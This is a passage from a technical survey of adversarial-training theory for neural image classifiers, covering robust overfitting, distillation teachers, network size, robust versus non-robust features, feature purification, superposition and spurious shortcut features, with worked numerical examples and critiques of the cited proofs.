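This push is the teacher's probability for the correct label minus the student's. If q = 1, it equals the slope of the loss in ordinary adversarial training, which is always positive. If q = ½, it is zero at M = 0 and turns negative as soon as the margin rises.

For an unlearnable example, the margin is V_i. A teacher that gives the label probability 1 pushes V_i upwards, as a fixed label would, while one that gives both labels the same probability pushes any positive V_i back towards zero. On learnable examples, both teachers give the correct label high probability, so the student learns w* from either.

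Lee and Chung prove that the confident teacher leads to the same memorisation and the same high robust test error as adversarial training. With the uncertain teacher, all noise responses stay near their initial size and the robust test error approaches zero. Their proof covers the uncertain teacher only up to a certain number of steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this limit exceeds the time needed for memorisation under a confident teacher by a factor of

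1/(m·P·(σ₀σ√d)³)

For the settings in Li and Li's simulation, the factor is 50.

In the theorem, the confident teacher is confident because it recognises v, which the student can't represent, so a strong teacher can be a bad match for a small student. Lee and Chung tested this on CIFAR-10 with one teacher of each kind and five distillation methods. They measured a teacher's uncertainty by its entropy, which is 0 for complete certainty and about 2.3 when all ten classes are equally likely.

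| | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's entropy on unlearnable images | 0.059 | 1.882 |
| Teacher's own robust accuracy | 66.1% | 57.7% |
| Students' final robust accuracy, average | 40.7% | 50.6% |
| Students' loss of robust accuracy after the peak, average | 7.23 points | 0.53 points |

The drop after the peak was between 5.1 and 8.0 points for every method with the confident teacher and below 0.8 points for every method with the uncertain one. But the ten students shared only two teachers, which differ in more than their uncertainty about unlearnable images. If the uncertain teacher gives softer probabilities on all images, that alone could reduce overfitting, since *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* attributes robust overfitting to labels that assign all probability to one class.

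Two other experiments partly answer this objection. Across 19 publicly available robust models, a teacher's entropy on the unlearnable images correlated strongly with its student's robustness, while the teacher's own robust accuracy was not a useful predictor. Lee and Chung also used two checkpoints from a single ResNet-18 training run as teachers. The checkpoint with the highest robust test accuracy reduced overfitting in its student, while the final checkpoint made it worse. Both had the same architecture and training data, so the difference must come from what happened late in training.

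The choice of teacher also matters more at a larger radius, as the theory predicts. Across four teachers, the final robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 student varied by only 2 points at a radius of 2/255, where hardly any images are unlearnable, and by almost 14 points at 8/255.

### Network size

A small network has more images that it can't learn, but it also has less capacity to memorise them. Li and Li approach this from the other side and ask how many parameters each kind of solution needs. They assume that inputs are bounded, that inputs from different classes are more than 2δ apart, and that a network of moderate size can classify clean inputs well without being robust. They then turn this network into one that also resists every attack on the training examples:

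- If an input lies within δ of a training example, the output is that example's label.
- For all other inputs, the output is that of the original network.

Because the classes are more than 2δ apart, no input is within δ of two training examples with different labels. The new network is perfectly robust on the training set, almost as accurate as before on new clean inputs, and just as fragile as before on new attacked inputs. A ReLU network can approximate it by computing the distance from the input to each training example. This takes N·D extra parameters, up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of training examples and D is the number of values in an input.

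Li and Li prove that, on some data distributions, even a network with a parameter count exponential in D has a substantial robust test error. They suggest that adversarial training may end in memorisation because memorising takes far fewer parameters than classifying new inputs robustly.

This argument is less convincing than it looks because it compares a general construction with a worst case. Some data may require exponentially large networks, but in the patch model a single neuron aligned with w* withstands any attack on the signal patch with a radius below α. Photographs probably fall between these two cases, since current networks reach about 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with far fewer than exponentially many parameters.

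The estimate for memorisation is also higher than it needs to be. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so N·D is about 154 million, but in Li and Li's experiments a WideResNet-34-10 with only about 46 million parameters classified almost all attacked training images correctly. Neither result covers training, so the existence of a memorising network with relatively few parameters doesn't show that gradient descent will find it.

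Li and Li's experiments on CIFAR-10, in which they widened a 34-layer network in steps, show more directly what happens in training.

| Width factor | Robust training accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64.19% |
| 2 | 79.82% |
| 5 | 97.37% |
| 10 | 99.57% |

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the change was abrupt. With an attack radius of 0.3, small versions of a simple convolutional network predicted the same digit for every image and reached 11.7% robust training accuracy. The same networks learned accurate classifiers under ordinary training. At 12 times the original size, the network reached 99.3% robust training accuracy.

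The gap between robust training and test accuracy stayed large as the networks grew, then gradually narrowed for the largest ones. Lee and Chung's counts suggest that this may be because a medium-sized network still has many images it can't learn and enough capacity to memorise them, whereas a larger network has more capacity but fewer images it needs to memorise. However, Rice and colleagues found that larger networks still overfit at the scales tested.

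### Memorising without losing robustness

Memorised noise doesn't always give an attacker a useful target. In a linear model, f(X) = ⟨w, X⟩, an attack with ℓ2 radius δ on the whole input lowers the margin of every example by the same amount, δ·‖w‖. Adversarial training then has an explicit formula for the worst case:

minimise over w: (1/N) Σ_i log(1 + exp(−y_i·⟨w, X_i⟩ + δ·‖w‖))

Chen, Cao and Gu (2023) study linear models in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*. They allow attacks on the whole input, measured in a general ℓp norm, and find that for moderate attack radii both clean and robust test error come close to the lowest possible values, even when some training labels are wrong. Wang and colleagues question whether this counts as benign overfitting, because Chen, Cao and Gu don't show that the trained model has a small robust training error. The model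 may therefore not have fitted the wrong labels.

Wang and colleagues' own result, that a network can memorise wrong labels and still be robust, covers two-layer networks with ReLU-like or some smooth activations. An input is yμ + ξ, where μ is the signal and ξ is noise with coordinates of about unit size. The attack on the whole input can have an ℓ2 radius up to the signal's length, ‖μ‖. Clean test error is close to the share of wrong labels throughout this range, but the radius must be smaller for robust test error to be equally low.

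The permitted radius depends on how training starts. Wang and colleagues choose the initial weights in pairs that cancel, so the untrained network outputs zero for every input and no attack can raise the loss. They therefore use clean examples for the first step. With very small initial weights, this step largely determines the early direction of the weights. That direction points towards the signal because all correctly labelled examples share μ. If the attacker could change the examples in the first step, the radius would have to stay below a fixed fraction of ‖μ‖.

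The table compares the settings of these results.

| Result | What the training attack can change | Radius | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Li | Signal patch | Almost α | At least about ½ |
| Lee and Chung, all examples learnable | Signal patch | Well below α, above σ per coordinate | Near zero |
| Lee and Chung, a few unlearnable | Signal patch | Well below α, above σ per coordinate | At least about ½ |
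| Chen, Cao and Gu, linear model | Whole input | Moderate | Near the lowest possible |
| Wang and colleagues, two-layer network | Whole input | At most ‖μ‖, smaller for low robust test error | Near the share of wrong labels |

Wrong labels in Wang and colleagues' model and unlearnable examples in Lee and Chung's affect training in much the same way, because the network can fit both only by memorising noise. The outcomes differ largely because the attacks differ in length relative to the noise. Lee and Chung's test attacker can change every coordinate by more than σ, so its total change can be longer than a whole noise patch. Wang and colleagues require d to be much larger than n·‖μ‖², where n is the number of training examples. An attack of length ‖μ‖ is then shorter than the noise, whose length is about √d, by a factor of more than √n.

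In the earlier ReLU example, with d = 10,000, 100 training examples and a signal of length 5, a neuron responded with about 1 to memorised noise and 0.25 to the signal. Its weight vector has a length of about 0.11, so an ℓ2 attack lowers its response by at most 0.11 times the attack's length. An attack of length 2.2 cancels the response to the signal on a new example, but on a memorised training example it lowers the response only from about 1.25 to 1. Without the memorised noise, the attack would need a length of 5. Memorisation therefore more than halves the attack length that the network can withstand on new examples, although it is harmless here against short attacks.

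## Robust and non-robust features under adversarial training

In the models so far, the only thing the network could learn besides the true feature was noise, which does not help predict the labels of new examples. Photographs probably also contain non-robust features, which are weak patterns, such as a faint texture, that predict the label on new images but that an attacker can erase.

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) proves that, in this case, ordinary training learns mainly the fragile pattern and adversarial training mainly the robust one. This result is much more favourable to adversarial training than the same researchers' proof that it can cause memorisation.

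### A strong, rare feature and a weak, common one

In this model, every class has a robust feature u and a non-robust feature v. Both are vectors of length 1, and the features of all classes are orthogonal to one another. Each patch of an input holds one of its class's two features plus Gaussian noise:

α·u + noise, or β·v + noise

The robust feature u is much stronger than the non-robust feature v, so α is well above β. But v is so much more common that β³ summed over its patches exceeds α³ summed over the patches that hold u. If u is ten times as strong as v, for example, more than a thousand patches must hold v for every patch that holds u. Li and Li compare u to a cat's ears, which fill a few patches, and v to textures that look like random noise to people and run through most of the other patches.

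The attacker may change every coordinate of every patch by up to δ. Each feature lies along a single coordinate, so δ is directly comparable to α and β. Because δ is at least as large as β and well below α, the attack can erase v but only weaken u.

The network has two layers and one output per class, and it predicts the class with the largest output. Its activation function cubes small positive responses, grows linearly for larger ones, and gives zero for negative ones. After some training, a neuron that contributes to a class's output has a weight vector of the form

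w ≈ A·u + B·v + a small remainder

A and B are the neuron's alignments with the two features. While the responses are small, the output for the correct class on a clean example is, apart from a constant factor,

(sum of α³ over robust patches) · ΣA³ + (sum of β³ over non-robust patches) · ΣB³

where ΣA³ and ΣB³ run over the neurons. ΣA³ is the measure U for the feature u. The second term could mislead someone who took u for the only true feature and computed V_i from all the other patches. V_i would be large for every example, and a network that generalises well would look like one that memorises. Computing V_new on fresh examples would expose the mistake, because v contributes just as much there. It is simpler to give v its own measure, ΣB³.

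A network can fit the clean data with either feature alone, so the outcome depends on which one training reaches first.

### Why ordinary training learns the weak feature

Early in training, each step raises A by a multiple of (sum of α³)·A² and B by the same multiple of (sum of β³)·B². Signal and noise compete in the same way, except that here all examples of a class contribute to both alignments. A and B start at about the same size because u and v have the same length, so the feature with the larger sum of cubes outgrows the other. Li and Li assume that this feature is v.

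The simulation has two classes, 16 patches of dimension 100, and 100 neurons with initial weights of scale 0.01. One patch holds u at strength 2, and the other fifteen hold v at strength 1. The sum of the cubed strengths is 2³ = 8 for u and 15 × 1³ = 15 for v, so v grows almost twice as fast from the same starting value.

The largest of 100 random initial alignments is typically about 0.025. As B rises from 0.025 to 1, 1/B falls by 39, while 1/A falls by only 39 × 8/15 ≈ 21, from 40 to 19, which leaves A at about 0.05. The correct output is then about 5, so the loss is nearly flat and u can't catch up. v also dominated throughout ordinary training in the simulation.

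Theorem 4.3 shows that, for large d, the error after ordinary training approaches zero on clean test data and one on attacked test data. The attack in the proof replaces βv in every non-robust patch with δv′, where v′ is the non-robust feature of another class. Robust accuracy falls to zero rather than to chance because the attack both removes evidence for the right class and adds evidence for the wrong one. The attack doesn't depend on the network's weights, which may explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool others.

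The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training favours fragile features in general. In the simulation, raising u's strength from 2 to 2.5 would increase its cubed sum to 15.6, and u would then grow slightly faster than v without any attack.

### What the attack changes

The simulation uses an attack radius of 1.2. The table compares the two features without an attack and under an attack at full strength.

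| | Robust feature u | Non-robust feature v |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patches | 1 | 15 |
| Strength in each patch | 2 | 1 |
| Cubed sum | 8 | 15 |
| Strength under attack | 0.8 | Below 0 |
| Cubed sum under attack | 0.5 | 0 |

The attack removes 60% of u, which leaves 0.4³ = 6.4% of its growth, or about 0.5 instead of 8, while v stops growing completely.

This works even if the attack doesn't erase v. At full strength, the cubed sums are (2 − δ)³ for u and 15·(1 − δ)³ for v, so u's sum is larger once δ exceeds about 0.32.

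In Li and Li's training algorithm, however, early attacks are weak. Each attack takes a single step along the gradient of the correct output, multiplied by 1,000 and clipped at the radius, and a network that has learned little has a small gradient. In a non-robust patch, the attack shifts the input along v by 1,000·ΣB³. This is enough to erase v once ΣB³ reaches 0.001, for example when a single neuron has an alignment of 0.1.

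Training therefore has two phases. At first v grows much as it does in ordinary training, until the resulting attack is strong enough to stop it. After that, only the robust feature keeps growing. With the simulation's learning rate of 0.1, 1/B initially falls by about 0.375 per step, so B would need 80 steps to grow from 0.025 to 0.1 if the attack didn't slow it down. Li and Li observed the switch near iteration 150. Until then, the network classified all clean test examples correctly but no attacked ones. Then v grew more slowly, and both u and robust accuracy began to rise.

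When v stops growing at this level, the clean output is only about 0.005. Its sign is right, which explains the perfect clean accuracy, but the loss is still almost as steep as at the start, so u keeps increasing. In ordinary training, v instead grows until it flattens the loss, and u stops growing.

The theorem on robust overfitting relies on the same mechanism, but there the attack leaves only the noise of each training example intact, so the network memorises. Here the attack leaves a robust feature that all examples of a class share. Whether adversarial training helps or harms therefore depends largely on what the attack leaves in the inputs.

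The attack stops v from growing but doesn't remove what the network has already learned of it. Once the attack pushes the v component of a patch below zero, the activation function is flat, so the gradient has no effect on B. The first phase may also be specific to this attack. PGD usually takes steps of a fixed size, however small the gradient, so it would attack v at full strength from the first iteration.

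### A gap in the robustness guarantee

According to Theorem 4.4, adversarial training produces a network that withstands every perturbation within the radius, on all training examples and nearly all new ones. The growth argument supports the claim that the network learns u, but it is more doubtful that learning u makes the network robust.

An attacker can write the other class's robust feature, at strength δ, into every patch. For a network in the simulation that has learned only u, the wrong class then gets 16 × 1.2³ ≈ 28, and the correct class gets 0.8³ ≈ 0.5. Li and Li consider this attack when they prove that a network based on u alone is robust, but they treat the number of patches as a constant and drop it from the comparison. Their conditions don't allow this, because they require enough weak patches that their cubed strengths outweigh those of the robust patches. Since δ is at least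 β, the wrong feature at strength δ in every patch also outweighs the right one.

As in the simulation of robust overfitting, no classifier can have robust accuracy much above 50% here. Two examples from different classes differ by only about 2 in any coordinate, so an attacker with a radius of 1.2 can move both to the midpoint between them. A higher measured value would mean that the PGD test attack missed such perturbations, which is plausible because the neurons for the wrong class have almost no gradient where their feature is absent. The curves for A and B don't depend on the test attack, so they are still good evidence for the switch from v to u.

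A different network could close the gap if α is more than twice δ. A neuron that ignores responses up to a threshold between δ and α − δ would respond to a true feature the attacker has weakened, but not to a feature the attacker has added.

The model is also simple in having two layers, orthogonal features and a one-step attack, and Li and Li name deeper networks and multi-step attacks as the next steps. The core of their proof assumes unlimited data without noise, and they argue that the noise terms stay small. The model therefore can't show whether a network would learn u or memorise its examples if both were possible. Li and Li report the same preference for robust features after adversarial training on three image datasets.

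### Feature purification

In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) argue instead that adversarial training mostly removes a small, harmful component from each feature that ordinary training has already learned. In their account, it neither adds new robust features nor removes non-robust ones.

Their data follow a sparse-coding model, which researchers often use for images, text and speech. It has a dictionary of d orthogonal vectors M_1, …, M_d of length 1, and each input combines a few of them:

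x = Σ_j z_j·M_j + noise

Only about k of the d coefficients z_j are non-zero, and k is smaller than √d. The label is the sign of

S = Σ_j c_j·z_j

where the c_j are fixed numbers of similar size, some positive and some negative. All the dictionary vectors help to determine the label, and none of them is weaker or more fragile than the others.

A robust network for these data has one neuron for each dictionary vector, with a threshold at about half the size of a typical active coefficient. An attacker can make tiny changes along all d vectors at once, and a linear classifier adds these changes up, so an attack of length about 1/√d can fool it. With thresholds, the inactive neurons stay at zero despite such changes, and the network can withstand attacks of length almost 1/√k. Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that low-degree polynomials can't achieve comparable robustness.

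Ordinary training comes close to this network but misses it. A typical neuron ends up, apart from its overall scale, with the weights

w ≈ c_j·M_j + (k/d) · Σ_{j′≠j} c_{j′}·M_{j′}

The first term is the pure feature. The second is what Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture, which contains a small amount of every other dictionary vector.

The mixture comes from gradient descent. Each step moves the weights in directions that correlate with the label, and the direction Σ c_j·M_j always does, since the label is the sign of S. Each neuron therefore accumulates a little of this direction, even if it starts as a pure feature. The same mixture appears with unlimited training data and a penalty on large weights, so overfitting isn't the cause.

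A numerical example shows why such a small component matters. Suppose d = 1,000,000 and k = 400, every c_j is +1 or −1, every active coefficient is +0.05 or −0.05, and there is no noise. Then each input has length 1, |S| is typically about 1, and the threshold is 0.025.

In a network of pure features, 400 neurons are active and each contributes 0.025, with mixed signs, so the output typically has a magnitude of about 0.5. The most efficient attack changes only the 400 active features. An attack of length τ shifts the output by √400·τ = 20τ, so it must have length 0.025 to reverse the prediction.

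Adding the dense mixture with a coefficient of 400/1,000,000 = 0.0004 changes each neuron's response to a clean input by about 0.0004, less than 1% of the 0.05 that an active feature contributes. These changes help slightly because they all point towards the correct label, together raising the output from 0.5 to 0.66.

The mixture has a length of 0.0004 × √1,000,000 = 0.4, so an attack of length τ along it shifts every neuron's response by 0.4τ. All 400 active neurons shift in the same direction, which changes the output by 160τ. An attack of length 0.004 is enough, about a sixth of the length needed against the pure network.

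The mixture barely affects the network's output on clean inputs, so ordinary training does almost nothing to remove it. Adversarially perturbed inputs contain much more of the dense direction, with the wrong sign for their label, so the mixture raises the loss and gradient descent shrinks it.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove two results for large d. After ordinary training, the network correctly classifies nearly all clean inputs but misclassifies nearly all inputs under an attack of radius slightly below 1/√k that doesn't depend on the network's weights. Adversarial training with a one-step attack then makes the network robust to every ℓ2 perturbation of about the same size. The sum of the squared weight changes from this training is a vanishing fraction of the sum of the squared weights.

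This last result assumes that adversarial training starts from a network that has already gone through ordinary training, whereas practitioners usually start from random weights. The choice made little difference to accuracy in Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, where a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 reached 45.7% robust accuracy at radius 8/255 from random weights and 46.0% from trained ones. But two networks can be equally accurate with very different weights, so this doesn't show that a network trained from random weights learns nearly the same features. The proof also raises the thresholds on a fixed schedule instead of letting the network learn them.

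### Two theories or two kinds of data?

The two sets of theorems are compatible because they concern different data, but the theories make conflicting, testable predictions about any particular real network. If Li and Li's model applies, ordinary training has hardly learned the robust features and adversarial training must learn them almost from scratch, whereas if Allen-Zhu and Li's model applies, ordinary training has already learned them.

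The angle between a neuron's weights after ordinary and adversarial training should show the difference. In Li and Li's simulation, the leading neuron has roughly A = 0.05 and B = 1 after ordinary training. If adversarial training stops v at 0.1 and eventually brings u to 1, the cosine between the two weight vectors is about 0.15. In the sparse-coding example, the cosine between the pure and the mixed neuron is 0.93. Allen-Zhu and Li compared weights this way in image networks, but they started adversarial training from the ordinarily trained weights, which favours a high similarity.

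The theories are more similar than their descriptions suggest, because the dense direction is itself a weak feature. In the numerical example, every input contains it with a strength of about 0.001, and its sign always matches the label's. A very small attack can reverse that sign. Without noise, the dense direction fits the definition of a non-robust feature as well as v does.

The two models differ in how well a network can classify clean data using only this weak feature. In Li and Li's model, v is enough, so ordinary training can flatten the loss with v before the network has learned u. In the sparse-coding model, strong noise can mask the dense direction, so the network needs the individual dictionary vectors to classify even clean inputs. This suggests that adversarial training builds new features where fragile ones are enough for clean accuracy, and purifies existing features where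 fragile ones are not enough. Real images may well contain both kinds of pattern, and neither paper tests its theory on the other's data.

Some adversarial examples fit neither theory. Under both theories, an attack on one network should also work on others trained independently. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested this by retraining each network four times from different random weights and checking whether attacks on the original changed the predictions of the other four. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 1/255, about half of the successful attacks had almost no effect on the others, so they exploited quirks of one network. At 8/255, hardly any successful attacks were specific to one network. Adversarial training gave some protection against both the attacks that transferred and those that didn't.

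### Features packed into too few dimensions

A recent experiment on superposition seems to support Li and Li's version, in which adversarial training suppresses non-robust features. Superposition occurs when a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. According to Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Gorton and Lewis found in 2025 that adversarial training reduces superposition, but they did not explain why. Elimadi's explanation is that the network drops its non-robust features and has fewer left to store.

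The network in the experiment was trained to compress 100 input features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Most features are zero in each input. Elimadi multiplied 30 features by 6.0 and called them robust, and multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and called them non-robust. Half of the training loss came from clean inputs and half from inputs under a one-step ℓ2 attack. A feature counted as dropped if its weight vector was shorter than 0.01.

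Elimadi ran the experiment at four sparsity levels, with each feature zero in 78%, 80%, 88% or 90% of inputs. At every level, the adversarially trained network dropped the 70 non-robust features and kept the 30 robust ones. At 88% and 90% sparsity, ordinary training dropped none.

The experiment's design made this perfect match almost inevitable. The attack radius was a tenth of the average input length, or between 0.9 and 1.4 for these data. A non-robust feature is at most 0.2, and all the active ones in a typical input have a combined length of 0.5 to 0.7, so the attack can erase all of them at once. An active robust feature is at least 4.7, which is too large for the attack to erase. The network also loses little by dropping a non-robust feature, since the resulting squared error is at most 0.04. Random noise of the same length might well have the same effect, but Elimadi doesn't report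 such a control or any features of intermediate strength.

Another experiment in the same paper fits the explanation less well. With all 100 features at equal strength, adversarial training still dropped more features than ordinary training and reduced superposition. No feature was more fragile than any other, and the attack radius, about 0.3 to 0.4, was too small to erase an active feature. The reduction in superposition must therefore have a cause other than the loss of non-robust features. Perhaps it occurs because overlap between features lets a change in one disturb the reconstruction of others.

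Elimadi also measured this overlap and found more of it among the dropped features, but that result is hard to interpret. The formula in the paper compares the network's 20 dimensions with one another instead of its 100 features. Correcting the formula would still leave a problem, because the weight vector of a dropped feature is close to zero, so its direction means little.

Elimadi chose the range containing the four sparsity levels because adversarial training consistently dropped more features there. The network also reconstructs its inputs instead of classifying them, so no feature predicts a label, and "non-robust" here means weak. Elimadi acknowledges that this only approximates the usual definition.

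## Spurious features that many examples share

A gap between training and test accuracy can reveal that a network has memorised noise, but it can't reveal a shortcut that works equally well on new images from the same source. For example, if nine in ten cats in a dataset are on sofas, a network may rely on the sofa to recognise a cat. The network will then fail only on images where this correlation doesn't hold.

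Average accuracy can hide this failure almost completely. In *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to recognise hair colour in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which few of the blond people are men. Average accuracy was 94.8%, but accuracy on the worst combination of hair colour and gender was 45.0%.

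### Shortcut alignment

Deng and colleagues add a shortcut to the patch model. One patch still holds the signal αy·w*, and another now holds

β · a · b

where b is a fixed vector of length 1, orthogonal to w*, and β is the strength of the shortcut. The number a is +1 or −1 and equals the label y with probability κ, the agreement rate. The remaining patches hold noise. Examples with a = −y are the exceptions, like the cats on grass.

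They track each neuron's dot product with b. Summing over neurons, as for U, gives a measure of shortcut alignment:

U_b = Σ_r ⟨w_r, b⟩^q

For odd q, the margin of a clean example is then

y·f(X) = α^q·U + β^q·U_b + V_i if the shortcut agrees with the label

y·f(X) = α^q·U − β^q·U_b + V_i if it disagrees

Here V_i covers only the noise patches. Like U, U_b needs a strength factor before anyone can compare it with the other terms.

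The table shows three single-neuron networks with q = 3, α = β = 10 and κ = 0.9, ignoring noise.

| Alignment with w* | Alignment with b | Margin, shortcut agrees | Margin, exceptions | Accuracy, same source | Accuracy, half exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0 | 1.728 | 1.728 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 1.853 | −1.603 | 90% | 50% |
| 0.12 | 0.10 | 2.728 | 0.728 | 100% | 100% |

The second network gets every exception wrong. Its accuracy is 90% on both training data and new data from the same source, and its average margin is about 1.5 on both. It could reach 100% training accuracy by memorising the noise of the exceptions, which would require V_i above 1.603 for each one. Its training accuracy would then be ten points higher than its accuracy on new data, but the gap would come from the memorised exceptions. Memorising exceptions to the shortcut resembles memorising wrong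 labels that contradict the signal.

The third network also relies on the shortcut, although its accuracy is perfect even on exceptions. If the signal in an exception were a fifth weaker, the signal part would fall from 1.728 to 0.885, and the network would get that example wrong. This dependence shows up in margins earlier than in accuracy. On new data the noise averages out, so half the difference between the two groups' average margins equals β^q·U_b, which is 1 for the third network, and half their sum equals α^q·U, which is 1.728.

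### Why exceptions matter during training

At the start of training, every example pushes the weights towards the signal. Exceptions push against the shortcut, so its net push is only 2κ − 1 times what it would be with perfect agreement. For q = 3, Deng and colleagues find that the network learns the shortcut first if

α³ < β³·(2κ − 1)

where κ is the agreement rate in the training set. At 90% agreement, a shortcut only 8% stronger than the signal meets this condition. Their theorem concerns a much stronger shortcut. After the early phase of training, the network's predictions follow the shortcut, and its alignment with the signal is still about as small as at the start. In their simulation with 98% agreement, ordinary training reached 97.7% accuracy overall and 0% on the worst group. When they made the signal stronger than the shortcut and kept the agreement rate the same, the network learned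 the signal.

Low variation, like strength, can give a shortcut this lead. According to *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023), a two-layer network's output early in training depends almost entirely on the shortcut if the shortcut varies much less, relative to its size, than the true feature.

What happens next differs from the case of memorised noise. A network that has memorised every training example has a nearly flat loss, so it stops learning the signal. A shortcut can't flatten the loss on exceptions. If the network has learned only the shortcut, its shortcut part stops growing when the pushes from the two groups balance, at

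β^q·U_b = log(κ/(1 − κ))

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) derives the value at which the shortcut part stops growing. It shows that the push towards the signal is then 4κ(1 − κ) times what it would be without a shortcut, where κ is the agreement rate. At 90% agreement, the shortcut part stops at 2.2 and the push falls to 36% of its original value. At 99% agreement, the push falls to 4%. An imperfect shortcut therefore delays learning of the signal, and the delay is longer when exceptions are rarer.

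The shortcut part that minimises the loss shrinks as the signal part grows, but it doesn't reach zero. The table gives its value at 90% agreement.

| Signal part | Best shortcut part | Margin, shortcut agrees | Margin, exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 2.20 | −2.20 |
| 1 | 1.57 | 2.57 | −0.57 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 3.28 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 6.11 | 3.89 |

The network classifies the exceptions correctly once the signal part exceeds about 1.4, but using the shortcut still lowers its loss. The loss formula from Qiu and colleagues implies that the best shortcut part approaches ½·log(κ/(1 − κ)), which is 1.10 here, as the signal part grows without limit. They state instead that it approaches zero, and they attribute the persistence of shortcuts to limited training time. Longer training would make the shortcut a smaller share of the margin but would not remove it.

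Their experiments fit this calculation. They trained two-layer networks on strings of +1s and −1s in which both features were functions of several entries. When agreement was high, the networks kept the shortcut after learning the true feature, even with a penalty on large weights. At 60% agreement, where the limit is only 0.2, the shortcut faded.

### An XOR signal beside a linear shortcut

These calculations start from a network that has already learned the shortcut. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows training from random initial weights. Each input is a string of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is the XOR function −x₁x₂, which is +1 when the first two entries differ and −1 when they match. The third entry, x₃, is the shortcut, which agrees with the label in all but a small share of examples. The remaining entries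 are noise.

Neither x₁ nor x₂ alone predicts the label, so a network has to combine them, but it can use x₃ directly. The network has two layers with ReLU activation, and both layers learn. Each training step uses a fresh batch of examples, so memorising noise doesn't help. The XOR signal has no single direction w*, so LaBonte and Muthukumar measure the length of each neuron's weights along the relevant signal direction and compare it with the size of the weight on x₃.

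Their theorem covers the case where the share of exceptions shrinks faster than 1/log d as the dimension grows. It describes three phases:

- In a very short first phase, each neuron's weight on x₃ takes the same sign as its output weight, so the neuron pushes the output in the direction of the shortcut.
- The weight on x₃ then grows exponentially. The signal weights can also grow exponentially, but from a much smaller initial push, by a factor of about √d, ignoring logarithms.
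- Once the shortcut gives most examples a large margin, its growth slows. The remaining push towards the signal becomes exponentially small in the average margin, so the signal stays near its initial size.

By the end of training, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% on examples where it doesn't. This training lasts about as long as the same kind of network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. The theorem doesn't cover longer training, so it doesn't show that the network would never learn the signal.

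The last phase of the proof depends on the assumption about exceptions. If the share of exceptions stays constant, the shortcut's weight eventually grows past the point where the two groups balance, then starts to shrink. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse this case only for a simplified single neuron. They start with the shortcut at its balance point, ignore the growing signal's effect on the margins, and calculate when the signal overtakes the shortcut. With a learning rate of 0.05 and an initial signal weight of 0.001, their formula gives about 370 steps for 10% exceptions, 1,700 for 1% and 11,000 for 0.1%.

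For whole networks with a constant share of exceptions, the evidence comes from simulations with d = 100. When exceptions were common enough, several neurons learned the signal around step 500, and the network eventually classified both the exceptions and the other examples correctly. The shortcut weights shrank but didn't disappear. The neurons also separated into two types, one with large signal weights and small shortcut weights, and the other with the reverse. Qiu and colleagues had seen the same separation in their experiments, but nobody has proved that it must occur.

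The separation suggests a repair that takes fairly little compute. If different neurons carry the two features, retraining only the output weights on balanced data can reduce the network's reliance on the shortcut without relearning the signal. Qiu and colleagues found that such retraining worked mainly by reducing the weights on the shortcut neurons.

### When an attack favours the shortcut

Adversarial training suppresses a non-robust feature because the attack can erase it. The same should happen to a shortcut that is weak relative to the attack radius. If the true feature is the weak one, training should suppress that instead and leave the network with the shortcut.

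The patch model supports this, with one complication. Suppose the attacker can move every signal and shortcut patch by up to δ along its feature. For a cubic network that responds positively to both features, the initial pushes are proportional to

(α − δ)³ for the signal

κ·(β − δ)³ − (1 − κ)·(β + δ)³ for the shortcut

In an exception, the shortcut already points to the wrong label, so the attacker strengthens it. Exceptions therefore push against the shortcut more strongly under attack than on clean data. The table compares the pushes at δ = 1 with those on clean data.

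| Signal | Shortcut | Agreement | Clean push: signal, shortcut | Attacked push: signal, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One patch, strength 2 | One patch, strength 2.5 | 90% | 8, 12.5 | 1, −1.25 |
| One patch, strength 2 | One patch, strength 2.5 | 99% | 8, 15.3 | 1, 2.9 |
| 15 patches, strength 1 | One patch, strength 2 | 99% | 15, 7.8 | 0, 0.7 |

In the first row, adversarial training stops the network from learning the shortcut, even though the shortcut is stronger than the signal. The second row has fewer exceptions, and the same attack increases the shortcut's relative advantage. In the third row, ordinary training would learn the signal first, but the attack erases the signal and leaves only the shortcut. In this way, a network could learn a bold background instead of the fine texture that defines the class.

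The role of the radius is easier to see in linear classifiers. In *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021), ℓ∞ adversarial training gives a coordinate zero weight if its estimated average is below the radius, even though ordinary training would use it. For a shortcut of strength β that agrees with the label in a fraction κ of examples, the average of value times label is (2κ − 1)·β. A shortcut of strength 1.25 with 90% agreement therefore averages 1. At a radius of 0.9, the classifier would keep this shortcut and drop a true feature of strength 0.8.

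### The choice of norm

For other norms, the comparison with the radius isn't enough. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) studies linear regression with separate groups of true and spurious features. An attack of radius ε increases the absolute prediction error by ε times a norm of the weights. That norm is the ordinary length for an ℓ2 attack, the largest absolute weight for an ℓ1 attack, and the sum of the absolute weights for an ℓ∞ attack.

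For example, take one true feature and one shortcut that always agree, and weights that produce an output of 1 when the true feature equals 1. The table shows how far an attack of radius 1 can move the output.

| Source of the output | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| True feature only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
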